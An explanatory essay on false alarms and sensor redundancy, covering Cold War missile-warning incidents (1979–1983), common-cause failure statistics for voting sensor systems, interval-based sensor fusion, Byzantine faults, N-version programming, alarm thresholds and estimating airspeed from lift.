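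A May 2025 executive order directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations and guidance, with final rules due by November 2026, so the section numbers and wording of these rules may change. A plant that wants to remove an instrument from its technical specifications still needs the NRC to amend its licence.

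## Incident records: false alarms in nuclear missile warning

Missile warning crews have only minutes to judge an alarm, whereas reactor operators with a doubtful gauge usually have some time to look for other evidence. No nuclear missile attack has ever happened, so every alarm so far has been false or has come from a launch that threatened nobody. When an event is this rare, most alarms will be false even if the sensors are very good. The next section gives the calculation.

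In the late 1970s, US missile warning data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado. Satellites were designed to detect the infrared glow of rocket motors, and ground radars to detect the missiles. NORAD sent its analysis to the Pentagon, the Pentagon's backup site in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. An intercontinental missile would arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast could arrive much sooner.

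Duty officers at the four sites discussed each detection in a conference call. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted these calls in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Between January 1979 and June 1980, there were 3,703 routine calls and 147 about possible threats to North America, with nearly two of the latter a week. Only four incidents reached the next level, a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers and starts measures to protect the forces. Nobody had ever used the third level, which brings in the president.

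### November 1979: a simulated attack on the live display

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack. The National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, puts the number at 1,400 missiles. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the apparent attack had the pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missile silos, and that it did not look like a local glitch because several centres saw it. But all of them were receiving it from NORAD's computers, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

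The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979) told President Jimmy Carter in *NORAD False Alarm* that SAC and the Pentagon, which had direct lines from some of the sensors, saw within a minute that the sensor data contradicted the warning. (Harold Brown was the defence secretary, Zbigniew Brzezinski the national security adviser and William Odom his military assistant.) The threat assessment conference judged the attack spurious in under six minutes, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. By then ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had left without him.

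Staff were testing the warning computers with software that simulated an attack, and its output somehow reached the live display. Nobody managed to reproduce the failure. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request failed for lack of money.

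Brown assured Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. Four months later, test data was mistaken for real data on two consecutive days, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March a radar's computer matched a simulated target to a real one. On 6 March a switch at a ground station in Australia was in the wrong position. Staff caught both errors immediately, and had warned every user of the second test 72 hours in advance. NORAD opened a separate test centre in September 1980.

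### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May 1980, a chip in the device that formatted the messages began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so they didn't show the false numbers, and NORAD had no way of seeing what it was sending to the other command posts.

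A six-second burst of false missile warnings on 28 May caused no alert. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, describes the longer alarm on 3 June. The clock times come from NORAD's records.

| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2 | SAC sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
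| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon calls a conference; its screen soon shows 220 missiles that have all already landed |
| 24 | The Pentagon raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32–33 | The conference and then SAC's alert end |

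The satellites and radars again detected no missiles. This time the displays also contradicted each other and did not follow any sequence a real attack would produce. According to *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), the relevant people recognised the alarm as false within two or three minutes. But formally ending it took longer than an intercontinental missile takes to arrive.

Pavel Podvig of the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2023) reconstructed the timeline and found no good reason to call a threat assessment conference when every command post already thought the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater had explained the conference as a way to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat.

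NORAD added a software trap to catch the fault, then ran its computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce it. On 6 June the fault recurred, but the trap did not catch it. SAC's displays showed 2,000 missiles, and SAC started its bombers' engines again.

The explanation is incomplete. Swapping zeros for 2s can produce 200 or 2,020, but, as Podvig notes, it does not account for the 9,000 missiles that appeared at the Maryland site on 28 May or the six that appeared at the Pentagon on 6 June. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect chip fail again.

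Besides repairing the chip fault, NORAD changed the line-checking message to remove the space for missile numbers, added error-detecting codes and installed a screen showing what it was transmitting. In the meantime it switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, an example of diversity. A White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated describes a telephone line kept permanently open so that people could overrule a false display at once. SAC's duty officer previously had orders to alert the bombers on any sign of attack. Under the new rule, described in a NORAD paper that the National Security Archive has published as *3/6 June False Indications*, SAC had to wait until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or the sensors confirmed it directly.

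### September 1983: the Soviet satellite alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the satellite command centre. According to the World Economic Forum (2018), his screen showed the detection as highly reliable and began to flash "missile attack".

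Petrov's staff also checked the satellite images and found no visible sign of a launch, but this check was only partly independent because the images came from the same satellites as the alarm. Contrary to popular versions in which he kept the alarm to himself, Petrov then told his superiors that it was false, as Podvig (2025) describes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. Ground radars, which work on a different principle, would have detected real missiles later in their flight, but they detected none. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that 23 minutes passed before he was sure.

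Petrov also reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. This was sensible, but the same reasoning would have made the false alarm of November 1979 look real, because the screens then showed the huge attack that an officer would expect.

The usual account is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds resembled rocket exhaust to the satellite's sensors, and that engineers later added a cross-check with a satellite in a different orbit. The evidence for both claims is weaker than for the American cases, because the Soviet Union published no investigation.

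### Confirming a warning with two kinds of sensor

The main safeguard, which American designers call dual phenomenology, requires two sensors to detect an attack through different physical effects. Sunlight can look like a rocket motor to an infrared satellite, and other objects can look like missiles to a radar, as in 1960, when a radar in Greenland reported an attack after picking up echoes from the Moon. One natural cause is unlikely to produce a false alarm in both, because sunlight does not return a radar echo and the Moon does not look like a burning rocket. Air France 447 lacked this protection because its three pitot tubes were all the same model.

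The rule helps only if someone can see what the sensors detected. In both American cases, the false data entered the system in the computers that combined or transmitted sensor reports. The command posts found the error because they also received data directly from the satellites and from the radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles. Radar data on intercontinental missiles went only to NORAD, so the other sites had to trust its analysis of those missiles.

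Confirmation also takes time. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile, and Colonel Odom wondered how to use the four or five minutes that seemed to remain, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). A second sensor may detect nothing because there is no attack, because the missiles are not yet in view, or because the first of them has destroyed it.

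Two sensors can also agree correctly that a missile was launched without showing whether it is part of an attack. In March 1980 Soviet submarines fired missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. Computers estimated that one of them could land in an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to Odom's (1980) *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, the threat assessment conference ended five minutes later, when the tracks showed that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. A few more minutes of tracking settled the question, whereas more sensors of either kind would only have confirmed the launch.

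### Leveson's engineering argument

Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, argues that past false alarms did no harm mostly because engineers were conservative, using simple designs and keeping software out of critical functions. Protection against accidental detonation, for example, relied on simple mechanical devices. She thinks this approach will not be enough for newer systems, which contain too much software to test exhaustively.

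Leveson argues that an accident can happen even when every component meets its specification, a possibility that standard safety analysis can miss because it looks for components that might fail and combines their failure rates. The Mars Polar Lander was lost after its legs unfolded during the descent and produced a brief, normal signal. The software was programmed to treat this signal as a landing, so it shut off the engines. In Leveson's account, a controller always has a model of the thing it controls, and the danger comes when that model no longer matches reality. The autothrottle at Amsterdam also fits this description.

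Her alternative, called STPA, starts from commands instead of components. Analysts list each command, identify when it would be dangerous, and work out how the system could issue it then. In 2005 the US Missile Defense Agency applied the method to its missile interceptors shortly before deployment. Leveson gives examples from a fictional version of the system. In one, a launch station switches from simulated to live interceptors, and the fire-control computer briefly fails to register the change. A "fire enable" command meant for a test could then reach a live launcher. In another, "enable" and "disable" commands travel by different routes and arrive in the wrong order.

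The 1979 alarm is good evidence for this view, since nobody identified a broken part and the trouble came from the link between testing and live operation. The 1980 alarm fits less neatly because a chip failed. But the failed chip could produce a false attack warning only because a routine line check used the format of a real one, which a list of component failure rates would not have shown.

Leveson's explanation for past success is harder to support. The absence of a nuclear war could be due to luck rather than good engineering, and the warning computers of 1979 and 1980 were not the simple systems she praises. She accepts that software-heavy systems have been much less reliable, so her claim fits the weapons' mechanical safeguards better than the warning system. Her examples show that STPA finds dangerous interactions, but not how many it misses.

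Leveson also opposes using artificial intelligence in nuclear command, because she sees no way to establish that it can be trusted. Podvig doubts that this problem would be wholly new. In June 1980, officers gave weight to numbers they could not trace, even though the sensor data in front of them showed no attack.

### How close the alarms came to a launch

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war in June 1980. People had recognised the error, and starting bomber engines can be reversed and only keeps the aircraft from being trapped on the ground. The limit on authority applied to an organisation, SAC, which could protect its forces on doubtful data but could not attack without decisions by senior leaders. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, Huessy uses the senators' findings to dismiss the idea that the false warnings nearly led to war.

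Brown said publicly that there was no chance of an irreversible action based on ambiguous computer data. On 7 June, however, he privately told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious" and that his confidence in the computers had weakened further, though he also expressed confidence in the human safeguards. He wanted the repairs to attract as little publicity as possible. His proposed public answers are therefore weaker evidence than his private account.

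Critics worry mainly that a false alarm could have come at a more dangerous time. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that officers might have gone further if one had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. The concern is not merely hypothetical, since a real Soviet launch during the March 1980 exercise caused a threat assessment conference only 11 weeks before the chip failure. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, argued that safeguards had weakened in the late 1970s, when US war plans adopted the option of launching while an attack was under way. An alert can also alarm the other side. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter about the 1979 incident, and Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department (1979), wrote that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

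Podvig's description of Soviet procedure makes it doubtful that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, as many accounts claim. A report of an attack had to go up to the General Staff and then to the political leaders. If they agreed, they could issue a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order but did not order a launch. The General Staff would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Soviet planners had rejected launching on warning alone, partly because their radars detected incoming missiles too late for it to work well.

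If Petrov had reported the alarm as a real attack, he would have removed an early check but not the later ones. No one knows what frightened leaders would have done, and US-Soviet relations were very tense that autumn. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports that a 1990 US intelligence review concluded that the United States might have put relations on a "hair trigger" in 1983.

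The American procedure also gave great weight to one judgement, NORAD's confidence in a warning. According to a White House table published by the National Security Archive, if that confidence was medium or high, the conference would move at once to the level that included the president.

### What partly secret records can support

The American documents are good evidence of what the screens showed and of the sensor data that contradicted the screens, because officials wrote them within days and several offices recorded the same events. They are less reliable on other points, such as whether forces went on alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that in 1979 missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, but Brown told President Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert. Brown had access to the commands, which favours his version, but he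 also had an interest in reassuring the president.

In the best-known story, Brzezinski learned by telephone at 3 a.m. that 2,200 missiles were on their way, and was a minute from calling the president when he heard that it was a mistake. The story comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who heard it from Brzezinski. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The June alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington and included a display of 2,020 missiles, so the later date seems to fit better. Brown's memos do not mention the call in either case.

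Some of the most important details are still secret. The Department of Defense at first released its June 1980 progress report, *False Missile Alerts*, with parts removed. The version that a government appeals panel declassified in January 2025 still lacks the passage on what commanders should do after a warning. There are almost no documents from the Soviet side, only semi-official histories, memoirs and interviews. Podvig is nonetheless fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known.

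These records are not enough to calculate how often warning systems produce false alarms. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no record of false messages caused by its own computers and communications equipment, and its staff could only estimate that such messages occurred two or three times a year.

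## Calculation and failure records: what voting among sensors achieves

Nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms keep fuller failure records than NORAD did, and engineers use them to calculate how much safety extra sensor channels add. The result depends mostly on how often one cause disables several channels, which is hard to measure.

### Two out of three

Suppose a reactor has three pressure channels and shuts down when at least two of them show high pressure. Each channel has a chance p = 0.001 of failing to respond when the pressure really is high. The system misses the high pressure if exactly two channels fail, which can happen in three ways, or if all three fail. If the failures are independent, meaning that one failure makes the others no more likely, the chance of a miss is

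3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.000003

or about 3 in a million. The vote is about 330 times more reliable than a single channel.

Assuming that sensors fail independently can greatly understate the risk of losing them all. Suppose ice blocks a given pitot tube on one flight in 1,000. If the aircraft's three tubes failed independently, all three would be blocked on one flight in a billion. But a cloud that blocks one tube usually blocks the others too, as on Air France 447, so the true figure could be much closer to one in 1,000.

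A common way to allow for this is the beta-factor model. It splits each channel's failure chance into a part that affects only that channel, (1 − β)p, and a shared part, βp, that disables every channel at once. The chance of a miss becomes

βp + 3[(1 − β)p]²

If 5 per cent of failures are shared, this comes to 0.00005 + 0.0000027, or about 53 in a million.

| Shared failures (β) | Misses per million demands | Gain over one channel |
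|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | about 330-fold |
| 2% | 23 | 44-fold |
| 5% | 53 | 19-fold |
| 15% | 152 | 7-fold |

When β is 5 per cent, shared failures account for 50 of the 53 misses. The gain cannot exceed 1/β, or 20-fold here, however many channels the designer adds. Reducing shared failures helps far more than adding a fourth sensor of the same kind.

### What the failure records show

US nuclear plants have reported equipment failures for decades, and Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database of common-cause failures for the NRC. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022) report in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* that, across all equipment, typically about 2 per cent of failure events in a group of two components disable both, half the figure from older data. In a group of three, about 1.4 per cent disable two and 0.5 per cent disable all three.

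These shares are well below 5 per cent because they are fractions of all failure events in the group, and a group of three has nearly three times as many failure events as one component. Relative to the chance of losing any particular component, the chance of losing at least two of the three to a shared cause is about three times 1.9 per cent, or between 5 and 6 per cent. The assumed 5 per cent is therefore about right for an average component.

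The share of failures that disable redundant equipment together varies widely by cause. Extreme conditions such as a surge of debris can plug the screens that filter a plant's cooling water, and about 15 per cent of those failures disable both screens of a pair. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, found that the starting estimates for environmental causes are two to three times the general ones. Ice on pitot tubes is an environmental cause, so the average share is probably too low for sensors exposed to weather.

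Recent data are also sparse. The database recorded 164 common-cause events in 1997–2001 but only 13 in 2017–2020. The decline is good for the plants, but it makes the estimates depend more heavily on older events, and Ma and colleagues think they may need a new method.

Ma and Kvarfordt's estimates cover pumps, valves, breakers and similar equipment, but not sensors. The best nuclear evidence on sensor channels is an older NRC report, *NUREG/CR-5500, Vol. 2*, which estimates failure probabilities for the shutdown systems of Westinghouse reactors from 1984–1995 records. The table gives failures per million demands and also shows shared failures as a percentage of the single-channel figure.

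| Component | One fails | Shared cause disables at least two of three | Shared cause disables at least three of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor | 120 | 7.7 (6%) | 2.1 (2%) |
| Pressure signal processor | 160 | 15 (9%) | 4.5 (3%) |
| Temperature-difference processor | 4,800 | 250 (5%) | 56 (1%) |
| Switch that trips at the setpoint | 750 | 42 (6%) | 12 (2%) |

The pressure sensor figures are less certain than they look. Analysts found three possible failures in 5,832 tests, but the reports were so unclear that they counted the three together as 0.2 of a failure. The shared percentages also draw on prior estimates from other parts of the shutdown system, which partly explains why they are so similar.

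Some parts of these systems were weaker than the sensors. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System*, the whole system had a 22-in-a-million chance of failing to shut the reactor down automatically, and about 95 per cent of that came from common-cause failures. Nearly half came from two circuit cards, one for each half of the system, that pass on the shutdown order after the voting. Maintenance work disabled both cards at one plant in 1989, while the reactor was shut down. Pressing the manual shutdown button bypasses the cards, and including this operator action in the calculation reduces the chance of failure by about three quarters.

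Records from the oil industry are less reassuring. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six Norwegian installations. They found 112 dangerous failures of pressure, level, flow and temperature transmitters that automatic checks had not caught, and 32 of these were common cause failures. They suggested a β of 15 per cent for these instruments, compared with the 6 per cent recommended in a 2013 handbook.

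Most of the causes were ordinary. Nine level transmitters used a measuring principle that did not suit the vessel. Clogged tubing disabled three pressure transmitters mounted near each other, and three more had their measuring ranges set backwards. Four flow transmitters gave wrong readings because the designers had expected more flow in the pipe. A vote among instruments with the same unsuitable design or calibration mistake would accept the wrong value. Adding a different type of instrument would help with an unsuitable design, but a technician who misunderstands the calibration could still set both types wrongly.

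Some installations had no shared failures for a type of equipment and others had many, so 15 per cent is an average over very different sites. Hauge and colleagues also counted failures as shared if they had the same root cause and appeared within a specified time, so the instruments may not all have been out of action at once. On the other hand, their β describes a pair. In a group of three, the failure of any of the three pairs can defeat the vote, so the chance that a shared failure does so is between one and three times as large. Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke (2021), in *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment*, therefore multiply β by a correction factor for arrangements other than a pair.

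Together the records support a β between a few per cent and about 15 per cent, which makes a two-of-three vote roughly 7 to 40 times less likely to fail than one channel. Claims of a several hundred-fold improvement need specific evidence that the channels do not share causes of failure.

### Missed actions and spurious trips

A voting rule can fail to act when it should, or act when it should not. Ottermo and colleagues call a component failure "dangerous" if it could block a needed action and "safe" if it could cause a spurious trip. These labels suit an oil platform, where a spurious trip stops production, but not the 737 MAX, where the original MCAS brought down two aircraft by acting when it should not have.

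The next table gives failures per million for five rules, assuming that each channel has a 0.001 chance of missing a real event and the same chance of a false signal. The first figure in each cell is for independent failures, and the second is for when 5 per cent of failures are shared.

| Rule for acting | Missed actions | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One of two | 1 / 51 | 2,000 / 1,950 |
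| Two of two | 2,000 / 1,950 | 1 / 51 |
| Two of three | 3 / 53 | 3 / 53 |
| Two of four | 0.004 / 50 | 6 / 55 |

One-of-two voting suits a system in which acting needlessly does little harm. Two-of-two voting suits a system that would do more harm by acting needlessly than by failing to act, such as the redesigned MCAS, which the aircraft can fly without. Two-of-three voting protects against both needless action and failure to act, which is why it is so common.

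In this simple model, a fourth channel brings almost no benefit, because every shared failure disables all four. In the Westinghouse figures, however, some shared causes affect only two or three channels, so two-of-four voting cut misses from shared causes by a factor of three to five compared with two-of-three. A fourth channel also lets technicians take one out of service for testing while the remaining three vote two of three. With only three channels, taking one out leaves two, and staff must either require both to agree, which raises the risk of a miss, or let either one act alone, which raises the risk of a spurious trip.

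### Choosing a value: the middle reading and overlapping intervals

Voting works for yes-or-no questions, but an autopilot needs a numerical value. Middle-value selection provides one by taking the median of three readings, as the computers on Air France 447 did for speed. If three speed channels read 270, 272 and 80 knots, the median is 270, while the average is 207, a speed that no sensor measured.

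The median can also hide a fault, because the output barely changes when one channel fails. The system needs a separate comparison that reports the outlier. Without one, the system may already have lost its protection when a second channel fails. The median also does not help if two sensors are wrong in the same direction, which is why the computers on Qantas 72 did not use it for angle of attack.

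In *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (1990), computer scientist Keith Marzullo developed a method that also accounts for each sensor's accuracy. It treats each reading as an interval that contains the true value if the sensor works. The intervals of any two working sensors must therefore overlap. With n sensors, of which at most f are faulty, the method finds every point that lies in at least n − f intervals and returns the shortest single interval that covers them all.

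For speeds of 270, 272 and 80 knots, each accurate to within 5 knots, the intervals are:

- 265 to 275
- 267 to 277
- 75 to 85

If at most one of the three sensors is faulty, the correct value must lie in at least two of their intervals. Only values from 267 to 275 knots do, so the method returns that range. It rejects the sensor reading 80 knots as faulty because that sensor's interval overlaps neither of the others. The resulting range is 8 knots wide, narrower than any single sensor's 10-knot interval.

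Sometimes the readings overlap in two separate places. For example, readings of 270, 278 and 286 overlap from 273 to 275 and from 281 to 283. *Functional Characterization of Fault Tolerant Integration in Distributed Sensor Networks* (1991) explains that the computer cannot know which overlap contains the true value. It has to return one interval covering both, from 273 to 283, which makes the uncertainty visible.

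Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, used proof-checking software to show that the result always contains the true value if the assumptions hold. He generally preferred a later variant by Ulrich Schmid and Klaus Schossmaier, because Marzullo's answer can jump when a reading barely moves, which could make a control system jerk the controls for no physical reason. If the lowest reading in the last example is 268, its interval just touches the next one and Marzullo's answer is 273 to 283. At 267.9 the intervals no longer touch, and the answer shrinks to 281 to 283. The variant takes the middle of the three lower limits and the middle of the three upper limits, so it gives 273 to 283 in both cases.

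The proof assumes at most one faulty sensor, so it does not cover two frozen sensors that agree. Suppose the aircraft slows to 200 knots and one sensor correctly reads 200, while the other two stay frozen at 270 and 272. The frozen sensors' intervals still overlap from 267 to 275, so the method returns that range and rejects the only working sensor. XL Airways 888T lost its stall protection in much the same way. If the designer allows for two faults among three sensors, a point needs to lie in only one interval, and the method returns 195 to 277 knots. That range contains the true speed but is too wide for an autopilot to use.

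### When one unit sends different values to different computers

The methods described so far assume that every computer receives the same readings. A Byzantine fault violates this assumption because one unit sends different data to different recipients. The name comes from a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan even though some of them are traitors.

Suppose two computers each apply a two-of-three rule to the same three sensors. Sensor A signals high pressure, sensor B signals normal pressure, and sensor C's weak output is halfway between the voltages for 0 and 1. One computer reads C's signal as high and orders a shutdown, while the other reads it as normal and does not. Both have applied the rule correctly, but they disagree, and each may treat the other as faulty.

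The remedy is for the units to exchange what they received before they vote. According to Technovelty's *Investigating Byzantine Failure*, handling n faulty units requires 3n + 1 units, 2n + 1 independent communication paths and n + 1 rounds of messages. Tolerating one fault therefore takes four units, and three cannot guarantee agreement because a faulty unit can also corrupt the exchange. The extra rounds take time. Loveless, Dreslinski and colleagues point out in *IGOR* that flight computers respond more slowly when they must agree on sensor data before acting, which makes control worse.

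Many engineers have regarded Byzantine faults as a theoretical curiosity. To correct this, Driscoll, Hall and colleagues (2004) described how these faults arise in ordinary circuits and listed cases from several systems. According to the safety research group RVS, one series of incidents almost grounded a fly-by-wire airliner type. NASA's *Test Stories* describes a laboratory test in which radiation produced Byzantine failures in a communication chip. In *A real-world Byzantine failure* (2021), a message to a system safety mailing list, Honeywell engineer Kevin Driscoll discussed an incident on an Airbus A330. He argued that the recommended fixes made a repeat much less likely but left the underlying weakness in place. These cases show that Byzantine faults happen in service, but not how often.

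### Programs written separately

The computers that compare sensors run software, and a programming error is present in every copy. One proposed defence is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the computers vote on the results. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that the idea comes from hardware, where parts wear out independently, and that design errors may not be independent in the same way.

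Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and each version ran on a million test inputs. The versions were reliable, failing on about 0.07 per cent of inputs on average. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as independence predicts, and on each of two inputs, eight versions failed. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

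By their counts, a vote among three randomly chosen versions would still fail far less often than an average single version, about 37 times in a million against about 700. This is a 19-fold improvement, but it would have been several hundred-fold if the versions had failed independently.

Supporters of N-version programming objected that the students had not followed the strict development rules the method requires. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed what the two of them did. The two had limited their conclusion to the one problem they tested. A single student exercise cannot establish the rate of shared errors in professional avionics, but it does show that working separately does not guarantee independent errors.

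Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, examined why separately written versions of a program failed together. Some programmers had made equivalent mistakes because parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs. Unusual sensor readings are likely to be difficult inputs too, so separately written flight software may fail together just when the sensors do.

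Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at the very high reliability the most critical systems need. At a rate of one failure per billion hours, a single test machine would run for about 114,000 years on average before it failed.

Cost used to limit the method, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made extra versions cheap and revived interest in the method. These versions can still share errors, the problem Knight and Leveson found, and versions from similar models may well share more errors than versions from different people.

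### Where to set the alarm

Comparing sensors requires a threshold for how large a difference counts as a fault. A low threshold produces false alarms because two working sensors never agree exactly, and a high one misses faults.

How far to trust an alarm depends on how common the fault is. Suppose a sensor is degraded in 1 case out of 1,000, and a monitor detects 99 per cent of degraded cases but also raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of normal ones. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are degraded and the monitor detects 99 of them. It also raises about 999 false alarms in the 99,900 normal cases. Of the 1,098 alarms, 99 are true, or about 9 per cent. For missile attacks, which are far rarer than 1 in 1,000, the share of true alarms is smaller.

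If a second monitor of the same quality also gives an alarm, and the two monitors' errors are independent, the chance that the alarm is true rises to about 91 per cent. Checking a satellite warning against radar relies on the same reasoning. If the same fault can trigger both monitors, the second alarm adds much less. A single alarm is also more likely to be true in conditions where faults are common. In a cloud of ice crystals, a speed sensor might be degraded in 1 case out of 10, and a single alarm from the same monitor would then be true about 92 per cent of the time.

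The best threshold also depends on the loss each error causes. If P is the probability that the sensor is degraded, given the difference observed, M is the loss from ignoring a real fault, and F is the loss from a false alarm, then the expected loss is PM from staying silent and (1 − P)F from sounding the alarm. The alarm should therefore sound when P is greater than F/(F + M). If a missed fault is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 per cent. If the two are equally bad, it is 50 per cent.

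For example, suppose the difference between two healthy speed sensors varies around zero with a standard deviation of 3 knots. A degraded sensor reads 12 knots too high with the same variation, and again 1 case in 1,000 involves a degraded sensor.

| Cost of a missed fault compared with a false alarm | Best threshold (knots) | Faults detected | False alarms per 100,000 normal cases | Alarms that are true |
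|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 6.0 | 98% | 2,300 | 4% |
| 100 times | 7.7 | 92% | 500 | 16% |
| Equal | 11.2 | 61% | 10 | 86% |
| One tenth | 12.9 | 38% | 1 | 98% |

The costs and the base rate are usually rough guesses, but a tenfold error in either moves the threshold by only 1.7 knots. The threshold depends more on how a fault changes the readings. A frozen sensor may read almost the same as its neighbour until the aircraft changes speed, and no threshold on the difference will catch it before then.

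Reactor shutdown is a fail-safe function, so it belongs near the top of the table, where a designer can accept that most alarms are false. False alarms still cause problems there, because each shutdown requires other safety equipment to operate, and operators who see many false alarms start to ignore them.

A fail-operational system, which must keep working after a fault, needs a low rate of false rejections. If an airliner's computers reject a working speed sensor, they may disconnect the autopilot or remove the stall protection, which can be as dangerous as the suspected fault. The designer can raise the threshold for rejecting a sensor, but then the system misses more real faults.

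Another option is to make the response to a doubtful reading less disruptive. A system might alert the crew when two channels differ by 6 knots, and disconnect the automation only when they differ by 11.

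## Models and flight tests: estimating a reading from other measurements

Comparing two pitot channels does not show which one is wrong, and it does not reveal the fault if ice has blocked both by a similar amount. Some airliners now calculate a speed from measurements that do not involve the pitot tubes, which can help in both cases.

### Calculating speed from lift

An aircraft in steady, level flight produces lift equal to its weight:

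mg = ½ρv²SC

Here m is the aircraft's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity, ρ is the density of the air, v is the speed and S is the wing area. C is the lift coefficient, which expresses how much lift the wing produces at its current shape and angle of attack. Below the stall, C rises almost in a straight line with the angle, so a vane reading gives C. The speed is then

v = √(2mg / (ρSC))

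Suppose a 60-tonne aircraft with a wing area of 122.6 square metres flies in air with a density of 0.736 kg per cubic metre, typical at about 16,000 feet. If its lift coefficient is 0.5, its speed must be about 161 metres per second.

A pitot speed of 100 m/s is therefore suspect. At that speed and the angle of attack the vane shows, the wing would support only 38 per cent of the weight, and the accelerometers would register the aircraft dropping. Level flight at 100 m/s would need a lift coefficient of 1.3 and a much larger angle of attack.

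A computer can make the same check without knowing the air density, because the lift equation gives the dynamic pressure as mg/(SC). Here that is about 9,600 pascals, while the pitot system measures 3,680. Leaving out density helps because a blocked pitot tube can also corrupt the temperature and altitude values used to calculate it, as in the BEA's example for Air France 447.

### When the angle of attack is wrong

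An error in the vane's angle reading causes an error in the calculated speed. If the lift coefficient rises by 0.1 for each degree and the true angle is 3 degrees, a vane reading of 4 degrees makes the estimated lift coefficient 0.1 too high and the calculated speed too low.

| Vane error | Lift coefficient used | Calculated speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 2° too low | 0.3 | 209 |
| 1° too low | 0.4 | 181 |
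| None | 0.5 | 161 |
| 1° too high | 0.6 | 147 |
| 8° too high | 1.3 | 100 |

A vane stuck 8 degrees too high would make the calculation agree with the blocked pitot tube. If the pitot system were working, the same vane would make a correct speed look wrong. Two such faults are unlikely to match by chance, but ice can affect both kinds of sensor.

An error of one degree is realistic. *Customizable Stochastic High Fidelity Model of the Sensors and Camera* (2021), which simulates the sensors of a small unmanned aircraft, uses a manufacturer's maximum errors of 1 m/s for airspeed and 1 degree for flow angle. In the example, one degree shifts the calculated speed by 14 to 19 m/s, so the calculation is much less precise than a working pitot tube. The shift shrinks as the aircraft slows, to about 6 m/s at a lift coefficient of 1.0, which is useful because stalls are a risk at low speed.

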